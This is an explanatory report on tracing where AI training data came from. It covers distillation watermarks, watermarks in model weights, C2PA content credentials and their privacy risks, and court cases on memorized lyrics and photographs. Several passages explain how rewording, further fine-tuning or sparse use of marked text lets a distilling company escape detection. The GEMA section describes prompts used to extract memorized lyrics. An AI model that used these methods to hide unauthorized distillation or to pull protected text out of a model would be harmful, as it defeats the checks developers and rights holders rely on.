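The student's preference is too weak to detect in an ordinary reply. With a green-list watermark, each group of preceding words has its own list of favored words, so the student learns a preference only after word groups that occurred in its marked training text. The test therefore has to look at those word groups. If the student's weights are public, the developer can do this in five steps:

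1. It collects marked text. The best choice is the replies that the company received, if the developer kept them. Otherwise it generates new marked replies on similar subjects, which will share many word groups with the old ones.
2. It runs the text through the student and records which token the student predicts at each position.
3. For each position, it uses the key and the preceding tokens to work out whether the predicted token is green.
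4. It leaves out any word group that has already appeared earlier in the same text, and counts each combination of word group and prediction only once.
5. It compares the number of green predictions with the number expected by chance.

Leaving out word groups that have already appeared prevents false positives. The student's input is marked text, and language models readily repeat word groups from their input. If the green word "away" follows "steel cabinet" near the top of a passage, almost any model may predict "away" when "steel cabinet" comes up again, even if it never trained on marked text. For the same reason, a developer who scores a chatbot's replies has to leave out word groups from the prompt. When Sander and colleagues didn't do this in a chat test, models that had never trained on marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. When they did, the average was 0.42, close to the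 0.5 expected by chance.

The test works because it counts so many predictions. The 2024 study scored 225,000 predictions with a quarter of the vocabulary marked green, so about 56,250 should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 205. If the student picks green tokens 25.4 percent of the time, the count is 900 above the chance level, and the p-value is about 6 in a million. In a 200-token reply, the same preference would add less than one green token.

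### How much marked text it takes

Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions with answers, totaling about 14 million tokens, then fine-tuned the original Llama on them. Both models had seven billion weights. The team varied the share of the training text that carried the watermark.

| Access to the student | Does the developer have the replies used in training? | Share of training text marked | p-value |
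|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Chat only | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | No | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Chat only | No | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

The last two rows are more realistic, because a company can collect replies through accounts the developer cannot link to it. The chat test also needed about 1.5 million tokens of the student's replies.

Watermarks that depend on more preceding tokens are harder to follow into a trained model, because longer token sequences recur less often in the training text. In a chat test of student models trained entirely on marked text, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the green list depended on one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and 0.04 with four. Many current watermarks use three preceding tokens.

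Further training weakened the trace without erasing it. The team took a student model whose training text was one-tenth watermarked and fine-tuned it again on human-written conversations. When the test had access to the model's weights, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

### Three watermarks compared

Gumbel-max, TextSeal and SynthID-Text can all leave a model's average word probabilities unchanged, but student models trained on the marked text still learn the watermarks. In the TextSeal study of May 2026, Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model write out its reasoning on 5,000 math problems, once with each watermark and once with none. They kept only complete, correct solutions without long repetitions, and dropped problems the student could already solve. They then fine-tuned the student, a three-billion-weight Qwen model, on each of the four sets, which contained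 between 1,991 and 2,408 solutions.

The team ran the open-model test with each student's own training text, the most favorable case for detection, and scored 1.4 to 2.2 million predictions per watermark. All three watermarks had clearly transferred. The p-value for TextSeal was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴, or 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ when the test gave more weight to positions where several words were plausible. The second figure comes from the best of several such weightings the team compared, so the first is fairer to quote.

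TextSeal gave the strongest signal at first, partly because more of its solutions than Gumbel-max's had passed the filter. When the team trained every student on the same number of solutions, or the same amount of text, Gumbel-max gave the strongest signal.

The watermarks did not make the solutions less useful to the student. Its score on a set of school math problems rose from 64.5 percent to between 75.2 and 79.9 percent after training on marked text, and to 75.5 percent after training on unmarked text. Watermarking can therefore provide evidence of distillation but does not prevent it.

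### Models reachable only by chat

Companies often offer their models only through a chat window or a programming interface that returns text. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a new test for this situation. It measures how training on the suspect model's replies would change a separate model, rather than counting favored words.

The developer picks a subject, such as math. It has its teacher answer 512 questions under the real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys drawn at random in the same way. It also collects about a million tokens of the suspect's answers to 1,900 other questions. For each set of answers, it calculates the average gradient in a small unmarked model, which shows how that model's weights would have to change to make the answers more likely.

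Most of each gradient reflects the subject and the format of the answers. The developer therefore removes the directions in which answers from 43 ordinary models vary most, and compares what is left:

S(k) = cos(suspect's remaining gradient, teacher's remaining gradient under key k)

p = (1 + number of decoy keys with S at least as high as the real key's) / 1,000

If the suspect model never learned from text marked with the real key, that key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy key, as in the rank test for data watermarks.

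Chang and colleagues distilled 1,200 student models of 24 kinds, with 135 million to 8.2 billion weights, from a teacher whose watermark depended on one preceding token. They did the same with a watermark that depended on three. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the new test detected 79 percent of the students with the one-token watermark and 45 percent of those with the three-token watermark. The 2024 chat test detected 29 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. Most of the students the new test missed had learned little math.

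The comparison is a little unfair to the older test, which does better if it gives more weight to words that had plausible alternatives. In a smaller experiment, this weighting raised its detection rate from 28 to 60 percent for the one-token watermark, but the rate stayed at 2 percent for the three-token watermark.

The new test needs a lot of marked text in the training data. With the three-token watermark, it did no better than chance when at most 10 percent of the student's 1,900 training solutions carried the mark. It detected over 90 percent of students once 75 percent of the solutions were marked. A company that mixed a few of the teacher's replies into a large collection would probably escape detection.

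The developer also has to guess which subject to ask about. The team tested 100 students of the one-token watermark at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The test detected all of them with questions from the math collection used in distillation, 74 percent with questions from another collection of competition problems, 14 percent with school math problems, 5 percent with coding questions, and 1 percent with general chat. A developer that asked the second company's chatbot only about solvents could miss a model that had learned its math from the teacher.

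The effects of continued training varied widely by type. After fine-tuning on unmarked code and science solutions, the test detected only 1 or 2 percent of students at the same false positive rate, no better than chance. After fine-tuning on math questions in several languages, it detected between 4 and 16 percent. Reinforcement learning barely affected detection, but this was a mild test because it changed the weights less than a tenth as much as the fine-tuning did.

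Chang and colleagues argue that the watermark survives in the weights even when it no longer shows in the replies, because the open-model test still detected most of the fine-tuned students. But that test used the students' own training text, and detection fell by 41 to 87 percentage points on other text. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the result shows only that the students memorized their training solutions, not that the watermark itself survives.

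### Students trained only on scores

A company can also train a student model on a teacher model's scores rather than its text. The student writes several answers to each question, the teacher scores each one, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A text watermark cannot pass to the student this way. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the teacher's owner can put a mark in the scores instead.

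The owner secretly picks a side in several two-way choices. One choice is whether a math solution ends with "Therefore" or "So", and another is whether a geometry proof uses coordinates. The teacher then adjusts its scores, which run from 0 to 100:

marked score = ordinary score + 5 if the answer takes the preferred side, − 5 if it takes the other

An answer keeps its ordinary score if it takes neither side or if that score is below 60. The adjustment is small enough that a clearly better answer still scores higher, but over many rounds of training the student drifts towards the preferred sides.

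To test a suspect, the owner asks up to 500 questions for each of four choices and calculates

T = (correct answers on the preferred side − correct answers on the other side) / all questions

A model may have the same habits by chance, without training on marked data, so the owner compares T with its values for 100 reference models. Half of these were trained on ordinary scores and half on scores with different hidden preferences.

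Li and colleagues trained four copies of a Llama model on scores from a Qwen model and four copies of a Qwen model on scores from GPT-6 Astra. All eight had a T between 6.6 and 8.3 percent, while the highest reference values were 1.15 percent for Llama and 1.5 percent for Qwen. None of 40 models from other families exceeded the threshold.

The perfect result covers only two sets of preferences, each tested on four copies. Because the team chose the preferences by hand, the test lacks the guarantee that a random draw provides and depends on whether the reference models resemble the suspect. Four choices also cannot distinguish many owners. When the marked models are tested against a set that differs from the true one in a single choice, they still score half as high on average as they do on the true set, which is above the threshold. If any two owners' sets must differ in at least two choices,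 the method can support only eight owners.

The habits mostly survived ordinary training. After 1,024 steps of fine-tuning on general conversations, the marked Llama model's extra preference for one closing word fell from 43.6 to 39.2 percentage points on one set of math problems and from 64.9 to 58.4 on another. The Qwen model's preferences for particular solution methods stayed at about 15 points, but training aimed at removing the mark reduced them to 1.8. Li and colleagues measured these changes against unmarked models that received the same training, but they did not report how often their detection test would still succeed.

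### Rewording before training

A company may reword a teacher model's replies before training a student model on them, perhaps only to give its data a uniform style. Rewording replaces both the favored words and the word groups before them, which leaves less of the watermark for the student to learn.

Chang and colleagues had another model rewrite the teacher's reasoning before they trained students on it. Their chat test still detected most students after light rewriting. After heavier rewriting, it missed most of them, although they had learned the math at least as well as before. A developer with the student's weights could still detect many students after moderate rewriting, but only by running the test on the rewritten text. The company would have that text and the developer would not. After the heaviest rewriting, even the test using the weights and the rewritten text often failed.

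### What a positive result proves

A positive result from the text tests shows that the student learned from text marked with the developer's key, but not that the company collected the text on purpose. People post chatbot replies online, and Sander and colleagues point out that workers hired to write training examples sometimes use a chatbot to write them.

The result also cannot identify a particular document or reply. The test adds up tiny preferences over hundreds of thousands of tokens, and thousands of different marked replies could have produced the same preferences in the student. The second company's model might have learned math from the teacher and the ostrelline advice from the trade newsletter. The manufacturer would need that company's training data to show that the advice came from the teacher, and would also need evidence about the teacher's own training to show that the advice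 came from the manual.

A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the company may have used too little marked text, reworded it, trained the student model further, or distilled a subject the developer did not test.

### Watermarks in an open model's own weights

People can also run the developer's own model on their own computers if the developer has published the weights or somebody has stolen them. They can then leave out the software that adds an ordinary output watermark. The developer can instead build the watermark into the weights, so that the model writes marked text wherever it runs.

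One older method, KGW-D, trains the whole model to imitate its own green-list output. Another, GaussMark, adds a small amount of secret random noise to some of the weights. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, give GaussMark's test for a text y as

score = ξ · ∇log p(y) / (σ |∇log p(y)|)

where ξ is the secret noise, σ is its standard deviation, and ∇log p(y) is the gradient that would make the unmarked model more likely to write y. If the text has nothing to do with the noise, the score follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 2.33 only 1 percent of the time.

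te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, published a method in August for mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The team trains three secretly chosen experts to favor a fixed green list. To check a text, the developer runs it through its own copy of the model, finds the tokens that followed a pass through one of those experts, and calculates

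Z = (H − Σμ) / √(Σμ(1 − μ))

where H is the number of those tokens that are green, and μ is the probability that the unmarked model would have chosen a green token at each point. Across eight models, the method detected 92.5 percent of 300-token texts at a false positive rate of about 1 percent.

The team then fine-tuned two of the marked models, OLMoE and DeepSeek, on ordinary web text for 1,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of texts detected.

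| Method | OLMoE before | OLMoE after | DeepSeek before | DeepSeek after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked experts | 95.3 | 60.4 | 91.6 | 65.5 |
| GaussMark | 88.1 | 38.5 | 86.3 | 37.2 |
| KGW-D | 90.1 | 17.2 | 85.8 | 18.6 |

Most of the loss for the marked experts came in the first 500 steps. The new method held up best, but after this fine-tuning its test still missed over a third of the texts from each model. The method also requires the developer to keep the unmarked weights secret, since anyone with both versions could compare them and find the altered experts.

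te Lintelo and colleagues did not compare their method with MarkTune, which starts from GaussMark's noise and then trains the model to strengthen the mark while keeping its writing good. On news text from a Llama 2 model, this raised detection from 71.2 to 98.2 percent at 200 tokens. Zhao and colleagues report that MarkTune's mark also faded under fine-tuning, but no faster than the older methods' marks, and remained substantially detectable after 1,500 steps.

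Marks in a model's weights can also pass to a student model trained on its text. When te Lintelo and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary Llama model on 40,000 texts from the marked models, their test flagged 79.2 percent of the student's texts with OLMoE as the teacher and 81.1 percent with DeepSeek, compared with 1.3 to 1.4 percent for students of the unmarked models.

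## Reading signed content credentials

Unlike an output watermark, a content credential is attached to a file and lists how the file was made and edited. The usual standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of more than 300 organizations. Anyone can check a credential without a secret key, but making a new copy of the file can easily remove it.

Suppose the ostrelline manual contains a photograph of sealed drums in a steel cabinet, and the trade newsletter posted that photograph on its website with the reprinted page. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, may then collect the photograph for a training set.

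### What a credential contains

C2PA's technical specification (2026) describes what a supporting camera does when somebody takes a picture. The camera first writes statements about the file, called assertions. These can include the camera model, the location and a thumbnail, and they must include a list of actions, such as "created".

Another required assertion ties the statements to this particular picture with a hash, a short number calculated from the file. With SHA-256, a common hash function, changing one pixel gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash.

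The camera then lists the hashes of all the assertions in a claim, and signs the claim with a private key:

signature = Sign(private key, claim)

Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate links the public key to a name. Independent certificate authorities issue certificates, as they do for secure websites, and C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. Since January 2024, C2PA has meant this list for certificates issued to hardware and software, so the certificate on the drum photograph would normally identify the camera or its maker, not the photographer.

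### What a reader checks

The software that reads a credential goes through roughly these steps:

1. It finds the credential, which is usually inside the file but may be in a separate one.
2. It checks the signature on the claim, using the public key in the certificate.
3. It checks that the certificate comes from an authority on the trust list, and that it was still valid when the camera signed.
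4. It recalculates the hash of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim.
5. It recalculates the hash of the picture and compares it with the one in the assertions.

If someone retouches the photograph, step 5 fails. If they also replace the stored hash of the picture, step 4 fails. If they then change the claim to match, step 2 fails. They could sign a new claim with their own key, but then the certificate would carry a different name or come from an authority not on the list.

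Certificates expire, so the camera can also get a signed time-stamp from an independent service. The time-stamp shows that the photograph and its credential existed by a certain date. If that date is earlier than the newsletter's page, it supports the manufacturer's account that the newsletter copied the photograph from the manual.

A successful check proves that the hashed content has not changed since it was signed. It also proves who signed it, if nobody has stolen the key. The hash may leave out some ordinary metadata, such as a caption stored outside the credential, so somebody could alter that metadata without causing an error.

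Everything else in the credential is only the signer's statement. C2PA (2025) explains in its guide to common questions that credentials do not show whether the recorded history is true. If someone photographs an AI-generated picture on a screen, the camera will sign the result as a photograph and the credential will pass every check. Labels for AI content also depend on the signer. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes a field that software can use to label an imported picture as AI-generated even if the picture came with no credential.

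### From the camera to the trained model

Suppose the manufacturer's designer crops the drum photograph. An editing program that supports the standard checks the camera's credential, stores it as a "parent ingredient", records the crop in a new list of actions, and signs a new claim with a new hash. A reader can still check the camera's signature, but can't check the camera's hash without the uncropped photograph, and so relies on the editing program's record that this check succeeded. A program that doesn't support the standard may drop the credential or leave it attached to a picture it no longer matches.

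Publishing a picture on a website can also damage its credentials. Armstrong (2025) reports that at the Canadian broadcaster CBC, credentials frequently lose information or fail verification after pictures pass through its storage system or are published on the web. Delivery networks, which send out copies of a website's files from servers around the world, often strip credentials when they resize pictures, but PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* reports that the delivery company Cloudflare has preserved credentials through such changes since early 2025.

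A crawler can collect only what the website serves. If the newsletter's site serves a resized copy without a credential, the developer never receives the record. If the file still has its credential, the developer can preserve it by saving the original file. Software that converts every picture to a standard size for a dataset makes new files, which won't carry the credential unless the software was designed to keep it. An investigator should therefore ask a developer whether it keeps the original files and whether it copies out their credentials before converting them.

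Even if a credential reaches the dataset, training does not carry it into the model. The C2PA specification distinguishes a file's content, such as the pixels of an image, from the credential stored with it. To train on a photograph, the software turns the pixels into numbers and calculates the gradient from those numbers and any caption. The credential is not part of that calculation, so it has no effect on the weights.

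Feeding the credential to the model along with the picture would not help either, because the signature matches only one exact file. If the model later reproduced the drums and cabinet almost perfectly, the new picture would have a different hash, and the camera's credential would fail the check. The company running the model could sign the new picture, but that credential would state which model made it, and the model contains no record of which training pictures influenced the result.

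However, the new credential can record what the user supplied. C2PA's guidance on AI content explains how to list prompts and reference pictures as "input" ingredients. If a user had uploaded the manual's photograph and asked for a similar one, the credential could show this, and the investigator would know that the resemblance might have nothing to do with training. But a missing entry wouldn't prove that the user uploaded nothing, since the software may not record inputs at all.

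### How often platforms strip credentials

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested whether social platforms preserve content credentials. The newspaper made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a credential naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with their default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to see. The test used one video on each platform, so it can't show precisely how often platforms remove credentials, and the platforms may have changed since.

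Platforms can remove a credential without targeting it. Magnet Forensics' *Getting to the source* explains that platforms build a new file from each upload, without the old file's metadata.

In larger tests of how often platforms label AI-generated content, the online publication Indicator posted AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts in its first audit, in October 2025. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit, in March 2026, of more than 200 items. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67 percent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images.

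These figures don't measure how often platforms strip credentials. An Adobe executive who works on the standard told Indicator that many platforms read credentials for internal purposes without showing users anything. Meta did not seem to be adding credentials to images from its own AI site, so those images had none to read. A platform can also read the credential, add a label and then publish a new file without the credential. Indicator's audit would count that as a success, but an investigator would have no credential to check.

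### Finding a lost credential

A copy of the credential may survive elsewhere. C2PA's guide describes two ways to find it, both of which work only if the signer stored a copy in an online repository.

The first is an invisible watermark. Software hides an identifying number in the pixels, in a form designed to survive changes such as resizing. A reader extracts the number and looks up the credential stored under it.

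The second is a fingerprint, a set of numbers calculated from the picture's visible features. Unlike hashes, fingerprints are similar for similar pictures, so a resized copy of the drum photograph should still have a fingerprint close to the original's. But a different photograph of the same cabinet might also have a close fingerprint, and C2PA recommends that a person review any credential found this way.

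Neither method restores the original proof, because the recovered credential contains the hash of the original file, which the resized copy doesn't match. The credential proves what somebody signed, but the investigator has to compare the two pictures to see whether anyone has altered the copy. Different organizations run the repositories, so there is no single place to search, and C2PA's members are still discussing how a reader should find the right one.

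A fingerprint search might also match a model-generated picture to the drum photograph, but that would not show that the model had trained on the photograph.

### Using credentials before training

Credentials are more useful to a developer before training than to an investigator afterwards. When the crawler collects a file, the developer can check its credential and store the signer, the date and the file's hash in a separate log. If the manufacturer later supplies the exact photograph, the developer can look up its hash. This would show whether the developer collected that file, but not whether it collected a resized copy. To show whether it trained on the file, the developer would also have to log which files it used in training.

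The developer can also use credentials to exclude files from its training data. It could drop pictures labeled as AI-generated, which would reduce the risk of training on another company's outputs. It could also follow the owner's wishes about training, if the credential includes them.

C2PA once had a standard assertion for such wishes, but removed it in January 2024. C2PA (2026) later clarified that permission for training and data mining is outside the standard's scope, although others can add their own assertions. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has done so with its *Training and Data Mining Assertion*, which lets an owner mark each use as allowed, not allowed or constrained. A developer must treat "constrained" as "not allowed" unless it has further information.

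Hardly any publishers use the assertion. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion*, a survey page from the news industry's technical standards body, found it in images on only 1 of 502 publishers' sites. That site was IPTC's own, which had four such images. The assertion also depends on cooperation, because it doesn't stop anyone from training on the file. If the newsletter's website has stripped the credential, even a cooperative developer will not see the manufacturer's refusal.

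### Text and office files

Someone who copies the ostrelline paragraph out of a PDF normally copies only the characters, and the credential stays in the file. If they paraphrase the paragraph, the new text won't match the original hash.

Exact copies are an exception. Since December 2025, the standard has covered plain text. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* is a software library that writes the credential as invisible characters, which persist when somebody copies and pastes the text. But the hash covers the whole signed text, so a single copied paragraph would fail the check, as would a full copy with one word changed.

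These invisible characters could end up in a training corpus if the developer's cleaning software doesn't delete them. A model might then learn to write similar characters. They would not form a valid credential unless the model reproduced both the signed text and the whole credential exactly.

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files can carry credentials, but people edit these files constantly, often with several people working on one at once. The current standard doesn't yet support editing and co-authoring in Office (Microsoft, 2026). A file that Microsoft's Copilot assistant creates can have a credential, but may lose it once somebody edits the file.

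Microsoft therefore adds a second marker inside the file, an identifier that remains through editing and co-authoring in its own programs. It shows only that somebody created or edited the document in a version of Office with AI features, not which sentences, if any, came from AI. If the ostrelline paragraph appeared in a Word report with this marker, an employee could still have typed it. Converting the file to another format can remove the marker too.

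### How developers sign files now

Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral all combine credentials with other marks, partly to meet the EU marking requirement. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that combining them helps because a credential can hold more detail, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Mistral announced its system on December 2, 2026, in *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*.

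| Developer | Files with credentials | Other marks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported files that Claude generates or processes, such as PNG and JPEG | Watermark in text |
| Microsoft | Unedited Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files from Copilot | Office marker; watermark in text |
| OpenAI | Images and Sora videos | SynthID watermark in images and audio |
| Mistral | Supported file types, with a time-stamp | Watermark in text |

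The coverage has gaps. Mistral's marks are always on in its Vibe assistant but off by default for customers who use its programming interface or Studio platform. Customers who run Mistral's software on their own computers sign files with their own certificates, so an investigator might see the customer's name instead of Mistral's. The Washington Post found in 2025 that the version of Sora for software developers added no credential.

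Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all offer public tools for checking files. If OpenAI's tool finds neither a credential nor a watermark, the result is inconclusive. Anthropic's credential, like its text watermark, does not show who created the content. If an employee had Claude convert the drum photograph to another format, the new file could carry Claude's credential even though a camera took the picture.

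### The privacy objection

The human rights organization WITNESS supports provenance records but warns that they can expose the people who make them. Its July 2026 report, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, examines seven scenarios. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes one in which a documentary filmmaker enters her name, email address and country when she installs her editing software. By default, the software uses CAWG's identity extension to the C2PA standard to add her account details to the credential of every file she exports. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but her name is still in the file.

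Other risks remain even when the defaults are careful. A government could, without any change to the standard, require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry a verified credential. Somebody could also collect the times, places and device numbers from a photographer's published pictures and work out her movements, even if no single file reveals much. Checking a credential can also leave a record of who looked at the file.

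C2PA addresses some of these privacy problems. Its specification strongly encourages software makers to let people control what a credential includes, and the 2024 version removed fields that identified people. Someone who uses a file in a new work can delete assertions such as the location, but not the list of actions or the hash, and the new credential must record that something is missing. To limit the tracking of readers, C2PA recommends that software look for a credential stored alongside the file instead of following a web link.

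In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) considers how the signer could also stay anonymous. In one example, a photographer documenting human rights abuses wants to show that she works for a news agency without revealing who she is. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify her either, because a court or government might force it to reveal her identity.

These answers would not have protected the filmmaker. Her name came from an extension outside the core standard, and she could not delete information she did not know was there. C2PA only encourages software makers to give users control, and a company can follow that advice while still hiding the setting in an advanced menu. WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* argues that, for this reason, technical standards need legal and institutional safeguards.

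Tracing a file rarely requires a person's name. To show that the drum photograph came from its manual, the manufacturer needs the hash, the time-stamp and a certificate that identifies the camera or the company. Anthropic's credentials, for example, identify Claude but contain no identifying information about the user.

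## Using the evidence to hold a developer to account

The ostrelline manufacturer could accuse the developer of using the manual, of reproducing it, or of causing harm with it. Evidence that settles one of these disputes may be useless in another.

| Accusation | What the accuser has to show | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The developer used the manual | A copy was in the training data | Training records or a search of the corpus; failing those, a data watermark |
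| The model reproduces the manual | The output, or in some courts the weights, contains a recognizable part of it | Replies to simple prompts, compared with the manual and with similar texts the model never saw |
| The manual caused harm | The model would have replied differently without it, and the reply led to the damage | Retraining without the manual; an influence estimate as a lead |

The manufacturer doesn't need any particular reply to prove use, but to prove reproduction it has to compare a reply with the manual and show that the wording is the same or nearly so. Copyright generally protects wording but not facts, so a thoroughly reworded paragraph may be lawful even if the 9 °C figure came from the manual.

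Harm is the hardest to trace to a document. Suppose the model tells a warehouse worker to keep drums of ostrelline at 19 °C, and the drums catch fire. The worker's lawyers may not need a source, because their complaint is about the advice, wherever the model learned it. The source matters if the developer blames a company that sold it faulty data, or if a regulator believes the developer should have filtered out a particular document. The developer or regulator would then have to show that the model would have given different advice without that document. If two suppliers' documents contain the same mistake, each supplier can blame the other.

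### How sure a court has to be

In most civil cases, English and American courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. German civil judges must be convinced that the claim is true, but they do not have to rule out every doubt. A test's error rates do not directly show whether a claim meets either standard.

Suppose a membership test catches 80 percent of used documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of unused ones. An investigator runs it on 10,000 documents, of which the developer used 100. The test flags 80 of the 100 used documents and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 unused ones. The probability that the developer used a given flagged document is therefore 80 / (80 + 99), or about 45 percent. A flag alone is not enough to support a claim against the developer, even if the accuser only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

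The general rule is

odds after the test = odds before the test × (detection rate / false positive rate)

In this example, a positive result multiplies the odds that the accuser's claim is true by 80. The final odds also depend on how likely the claim was before the test.

| Chance of use before the test | Chance after a positive result |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |

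The probability before the test has to come from other evidence. It is fairly high if the reply repeats a temperature that appears only in the manual and the newsletter, and much lower if the manufacturer tested all its publications and complained about the one with the highest score.

An 80 percent detection rate is also optimistic. Banaei and colleagues reached 8.8 percent, and at that rate the same 10,000 documents would produce about 9 correct flags and 99 false ones.

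### The song lyrics in Munich

The leading court rulings on memorized text did not depend on membership tests. GEMA, a German society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine German song lyrics. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court I ruled that two of OpenAI's models contained the lyrics and that this counted as copying. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), sets out the evidence in detail.

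OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics, so GEMA only had to show that the models had memorized them. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the lyrics of each song, then for the chorus and the first two verses. The chatbot did not search online. For some of the tests, the lawyers used custom versions of the chatbot, in which they had switched search off and told the chatbot it was an expert who knew all song lyrics. The replies contained mistakes, but the court found the lyrics clearly recognizable and thought them too long and complex to have appeared by chance.

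OpenAI argued that users can provoke such outputs. To demonstrate this, it gave the chatbot a riddle with 13 tasks whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. One task was to write 6 times 6 as a number, which gave the "36" in "36 Grad". The court thought the riddle supported GEMA's case, because GEMA's short questions contained no such steering. Any accuser can make a similar check by counting how much of the disputed text is already in the prompt.

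The court found it enough that simple prompts could bring the lyrics out, so GEMA did not have to show where in the weights they were. The court also left open how memorization works. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which is legally a copy of a song even though compression discards part of the sound. German law lets companies copy works to analyze them, but the court held that this exception covers assembling the training data and not memorizing the works.

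The judgment also mentions measuring how certain the model is of its output as a method for cases in which the training data is secret. The court did not have to rely on this method. An accuser who did would also need comparison texts that the model was not trained on.

### Choosing the best of 352 songs

In July 2026, the same court largely ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, whose program generates music. The judgment of the Munich Regional Court I (2026) records that Suno's training data contained the six works in dispute and that Suno had copied them from YouTube by getting around a download barrier. GEMA gave the program each song's original lyrics, title and a musical style, but nothing about the melody or harmony. The court then did its own musicological analysis, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

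GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan", and 4 times for "Mambo No. 5". Suno makes two recordings for each prompt, so GEMA could choose from 352 versions of "Atemlos". If an unrelated recording had a 1 percent chance of sounding as close to the original as the one GEMA chose, there would be a 97 percent chance that at least one of 352 did. For the eight versions of "Mambo No. 5", the chance would be 8 percent.

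The real chance of matching a whole melody by luck is surely far below 1 percent, and GEMA told the court that its other attempts had also produced infringing songs. Still, an accuser should report both the best match and how many attempts matched. A good comparison would be to enter the lyrics of songs that Suno had never trained on and count how often the output still matched the original melody.

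Suno objected that GEMA had used complex prompts. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reports that the court rejected the objection because the prompts were simple and open-ended, and because the memorized data, not the prompts, largely determined the music.

### The photographs in London

On November 4, 2025, a week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, claiming that the model itself was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, she found that the weights do not store the photographs and are purely the product of patterns learned in training.

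The two courts had very different evidence. GEMA had replies that reproduced particular lyrics. In the London case, Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that both sides agreed that the weights store no visual information from the training pictures. Experts explained how this type of model works, but the judge had no near-perfect copy of a photograph to explain, and the legal scholar Despoina Farmaki points out that there was no evidence that the model had memorized the photographs.

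The courts may still disagree about the law. According to Bristows' *The judgment in Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English court accepted that models can rebuild training pictures through memorization but did not treat this as storing copies. The Munich court treated memorization itself as copying.

Getty had also claimed that Stability infringed its copyright by training on the photographs, but dropped this claim because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. Testing the finished model could not have helped, because the weights do not record where it was trained. Getty would have needed records from Stability or from the company that supplied the computers.

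Getty did win a small part of the case, on trademarks. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with imitations of the visible watermarks that Getty and its subsidiary iStock put on their photographs. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) describes experiments in which Getty's lawyers and an expert designed prompts to produce these marks. The judge also wanted evidence that real users in the UK had seen them, and JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* reports that she found it only for the earlier versions.

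She attributed the marks to memorization. Since the same mark appears on many pictures, an imitation of it is good evidence that Stability trained on Getty's pictures, but it does not show which ones.

Farmaki warns against citing research on memorization as general evidence of infringement, because models memorize only a small part of their training data. Courts look at whether the model can reproduce the work in dispute. In the American case *Kadrey v. Meta*, a judge noted in June 2025 that Meta's Llama would not produce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to extract them.

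### Appeals and later cases

OpenAI's case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Suno could still appeal in early September, when The Freelance published *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that a key question is whether a model has to store a copy of a work to be an "infringing copy". Getty argues that a model qualifies if making its weights in the UK would have been an infringement. If the court agrees, an accuser in England could win without showing that the model memorized anything, and evidence of how the developer used the work would matter more than extraction tests.

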